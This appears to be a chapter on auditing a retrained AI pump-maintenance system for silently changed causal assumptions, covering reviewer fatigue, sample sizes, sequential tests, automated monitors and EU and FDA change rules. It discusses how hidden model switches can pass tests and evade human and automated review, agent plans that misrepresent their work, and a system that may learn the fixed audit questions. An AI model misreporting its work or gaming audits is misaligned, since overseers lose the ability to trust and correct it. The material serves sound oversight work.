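People who oversee agents every day face the same problem under time pressure. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about the software agents they used at work. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks together with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. In reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts, each of which could fail in a causal audit:

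| Developers' shortcut | How it could fail for the pump system |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work | The system's file contains Model A, but its advice follows Model B |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Both models do equally well on the operator's logs |
| Skim for anything odd | An arrow from vibration to failure looks as ordinary as one from wear to failure |
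| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The system uses variables that the reviewer has never worked with, such as humming |

Developers also complained that they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Retraining creates the same burden, since it can alter any assumption, including ones nobody meant to change.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and habits may have changed since. The interviews also didn't measure how often the shortcuts lead to mistakes. But the developers were experienced users, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less expertise to find oversight harder.

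Practice may not help reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely ("approval fatigue"). They also lose skills they no longer practise and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

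The argument draws on decades of research into automation, but the evidence about AI agents is more limited. Some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and some from the developer interviews, which share an author with the paper. None of it comes from following a team of reviewers for months and counting the errors they miss. Still, an engineer who has approved 200 uneventful audit reports will probably not read the next one very carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate points of friction.

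The company can also test its reviewers by altering an assumption in a copy of the system, mixing reports on that copy with the real ones, and counting how many of the planted changes they catch. If each reviewer catches 54%, as in the third Magentic-UI study, one reviewer would miss 46%, and two working separately would both miss about 21% if their mistakes are independent. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people tend to agree with an AI system's judgement if they see it before forming their own. Each reviewer should therefore write down what a damper ought to do before reading either version's forecast.

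### What a complete audit would cost

Reviewers need measurements to review, and measurements cost money. Suppose the auditor describes a pump with a damper and asks the system whether the pump will fail, starting a new conversation each time. If the system's answers vary from one conversation to the next and "yes" comes up as often as its causal model implies, the share of "yes" answers should be 14% under Model A and 6.2% under Model B. The number of answers needed from each version to tell two such rates apart is

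n = [ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)) ]² / (p_1 − p_2)²

Here p_1 is 0.14, p_2 is 0.062 and p is their average, 0.101. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The result is about 235 answers per version.

That is manageable for one question, but a causal model with 20 variables has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and a complete audit would check whether setting the first variable in each pair affects the second. At 235 answers per pair, this comes to about 89,000 answers per version. If nothing has changed, 5% of the 380 tests will still report a change, giving 19 false alarms. If two relations have really changed, the audit will find 1.6 of them on average, and more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false, so few reviewers would still be reading carefully by the tenth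 alarm.

The calculation also assumes that the system gives each answer as often as its forecast implies. A system that always gives the more likely answer will reply "no" every time under both models. The auditor then has to either ask for a percentage or infer the forecast from the system's choices, as the behavioural methods do. Asking for a percentage takes far fewer questions, but the stated figure may differ from the one the system acts on.

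### Asking fewer questions

Most of the 380 pairs don't affect any decision. If the factory can carry out only five interventions, such as fitting a damper or replacing a bearing early, and cares about only two outcomes, failures and injuries, there are ten relations to test.

The auditor can limit false alarms by dividing the 5% among the tests. With ten tests, each may raise a false alarm only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the audit to 5% at most. Each test is then stricter and needs about 400 answers instead of 235. Dividing the 5% among all 380 pairs would raise that to about 650 answers per pair.

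Adaptive sampling does save questions, because the auditor stops as soon as the answers are clear. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a standard method in the 1940s. Suppose the old version forecasts a failure rate of 14% with a damper and the auditor wants to know whether the new version's forecast has fallen to 6.2%:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Add 0.09 whenever the new version answers that the pump survives, and subtract 0.81 whenever it answers that the pump fails. (These are the log odds that each answer provides in favour of the lower rate.)
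3. Report a change if the total reaches 5.1, and no change if it falls to −1.6. These limits correspond to a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

On average, the test needs about 50 answers if the forecast hasn't changed and about 130 if it has.

| Plan | Answers per version if nothing changed | False alarms if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 380 pairs, no correction | 89,000 | 19 on average |
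| All 380 pairs, corrected | 247,000 | 5% chance of any |
| Ten relations, corrected | 4,000 | 5% chance of any |
| Ten relations, corrected and adaptive | 500 | 5% chance of any |

The adaptive plan requires a precise baseline. About 2,000 answers per relation would estimate the old version's 14% to within 1.5 percentage points, so the baseline for ten relations requires 20,000 answers. The auditor collects these only once, and the adaptive plan needs fewer answers overall from the fifth new version onwards.

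The running total, however, detects only a fall. If the new version's forecast rises to 25%, the extra failures will push the total towards "no change" even faster, so the auditor needs a second total to detect a rise. The test can also miss small changes. Telling 14% from 11% with the original method takes about 1,900 answers per version, and telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 11,000. Even for changes of the size the test was designed to detect, 80% power means missing one in five.

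The other 370 pairs go unchecked. A revised assumption about how speed affects wear might not matter today but could mislead the factory next year, when it buys motors with adjustable speed. The auditor could test ten randomly chosen pairs at each audit, though each pair would then come up only once in 37 audits on average. Any list of pairs will also miss variables that the system has only just started to use.

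### Automated auditors

A language model could put all these questions to the system in an afternoon, and it could read every line of a log that a person would skim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight models find the decisions a user ought to check. In one experiment, which resembles a hidden switch from Model B to Model A, the researchers changed five behaviours in a software project so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed all the existing tests. For example, a program that was supposed to count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning.

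The automated monitors found many of these changes but were far from reliable. No model scored above 0.73 on any of the test's three measures, where 1 is a perfect score. Most did better when Sun and colleagues first sorted the evidence into a graph that linked each behaviour to its source. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger models, improved from 0.43 to 0.57 on one measure and from 0.46 to 0.67 on another, and stayed at 0.60 on the third.

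These monitors could compare the code with a document that described the correct behaviour. Auditors of causal assumptions seldom have one. They can use the baseline instead to find what changed, but not to judge whether the change was right.

An automated auditor that judges whether a change was right has to use causal assumptions of its own. If it learned from maintenance manuals that vibration damages pumps, it will flag a switch from Model B to Model A as an error and approve the reverse, whichever model is true. If the company built the auditor and the pump system on the same language model, the two may agree because they share a mistake. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more when they agreed. That is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

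Four precautions would help:

- Put the intervention questions to the auditor itself, and record where its forecasts differ from those of the system and of the factory's engineers.
- Plant changes in both directions, from Model A to Model B and from Model B to Model A. An auditor that catches only one kind is judging by its own assumptions.
- Ask it to report differences, and leave the question of which version is right to people and experiments.
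- Keep the auditor's version fixed. After an upgrade, have the new auditor score the old answers again, since otherwise a change in the auditor can look like a change in the system.

How people and automated auditors divide the work also affects how many changes they catch. Suppose the automated auditor catches 60% of changes and a person catches 54%. If both check everything and their errors are independent, together they catch about 82%. If the person sees only what the auditor has flagged, and is no better at judging flagged cases than others, together they catch only about 32%. The factory should therefore also give its engineers a random sample of the cases that the automated auditor did not flag.

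### What the law counts as a change

The EU's AI Act has a test for when a modified high-risk system needs a new assessment. High-risk systems include some used in employment, medical devices and critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, explains how the rules apply to later changes. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input for the analysis.

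Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

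These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The pump system might never be subject to them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not qualify. A system that only saves money on repairs would therefore probably not qualify, but one meant to prevent explosions might.

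Neither article mentions causal assumptions. The requirements behind them cover matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Annex IV of the Act asks providers to document the assumptions behind their main design choices, but those are the designers' assumptions, not the ones the system has learned. Suppose the provider of a high-risk pump system declares in advance that it will retrain the system every month and keep its accuracy on held-back records above a certain level. A retraining that replaces Model B with Model A would reverse the advice about dampers without lowering this accuracy, so it would still fit what the provider declared.

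A regulator could argue otherwise. CERRE suggests that official guidance should treat a change in behaviour as relevant if it significantly affects how well the system meets its functional requirements, and good advice about dampers could be such a requirement. But somebody would first have to notice the reversal. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad definition allows more later changes without a new assessment.

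The legal test of substantial modification may also miss changes that arise when one system affects another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system hasn't changed, but "high risk" now describes a different group of patients, so its alarms may get worse. Its causal assumption about how risk relates to deterioration is now out of date, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

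The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the procedure for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying for permission each time. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for methods of retraining and evaluating performance, but it doesn't require evidence about which causal assumptions the software relies on.

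Both regimes would let a company include such evidence voluntarily. The provider of a pump system could declare that retraining may change the forecast benefit of a damper by up to 2 points, and that any larger change will trigger a review. The amended AI Act also gives European regulators some means to request this evidence. For systems it supervises directly, the European Commission's AI Office may order operators to provide access and explanations, and may appoint independent experts and auditors.

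### A schedule for the pump system

The auditor should set the baseline before the system goes into use. For each of the ten relations, the baseline includes the system's forecast with and without the intervention, and its answers to control questions that would expose a change in its utilities. The auditor also saves the weights, the instructions, any stored notes and the version of the automated auditor. The factory then determines how large a change in the forecasts would alter its decisions. If a damper costs 5% as much as a failure, it is worth installing only when it is forecast to lower the chance of failure by more than 5 percentage points.

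Auditors should ask the same questions about interventions in every audit, because new wording alone can change the system's answers. They must also keep these questions secret from whoever trains the system. If the system's forecasts stay the same on the usual questions but change on a reserve set with different wording, it may have learned the usual questions.

Some events call for an audit before the system's advice goes any further:

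| Event | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the system, or its supplier replaces the underlying model | Ask all the fixed questions |
| The system gains new tools or permissions, such as ordering parts itself | Add questions about what it can now do |
| Someone edits its instructions or stored notes | Ask the questions that the edit bears on, with the new text in place |
| Another system that supplies its data changes | Repeat the questions with the new data |
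| The factory gains a new remedy, such as a rubber sleeve | Add the remedy to the list and set a baseline for it |
| Real failure rates depart from the forecasts | Ask all the fixed questions and check the system's data |
| Nothing has happened for three months | Ask all the fixed questions anyway |

New tools and permissions should also prompt another audit, even if the causal model stays the same, because a wrong assumption could then do more damage. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world. The three-month limit is a matter of judgement, and a factory that can fit dampers to a thousand pumps in a week should choose a shorter one.

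If a running total signals a change, the auditor proceeds in stages:

1. Ask about 400 reserve questions of each version. If the difference disappears, record a false alarm and stop.
2. Put the control questions to both versions. If the system's utilities have changed, correct for that and recalculate.
3. Inspect the activations, if the auditor has access, to find out whether the use of a variable has changed or only its encoding.
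4. If the change crosses the line for a decision, keep the old version in charge of that decision. Give the evidence to two reviewers who know the machinery, and have each write down a forecast before seeing the system's.
5. If the reviewers cannot tell which version is right, run an experiment on the pumps.

The sample-size formula also applies to pumps. To find out whether dampers leave the failure rate at 14% or reduce it to 6.2%, the factory would have to fit them to about 235 randomly chosen pumps and leave another 235 without. A factory with 80 pumps would have to pool its results with other factories or collect them over several years. Until then, its engineers would have to decide whether to fit dampers without knowing which version is correct.
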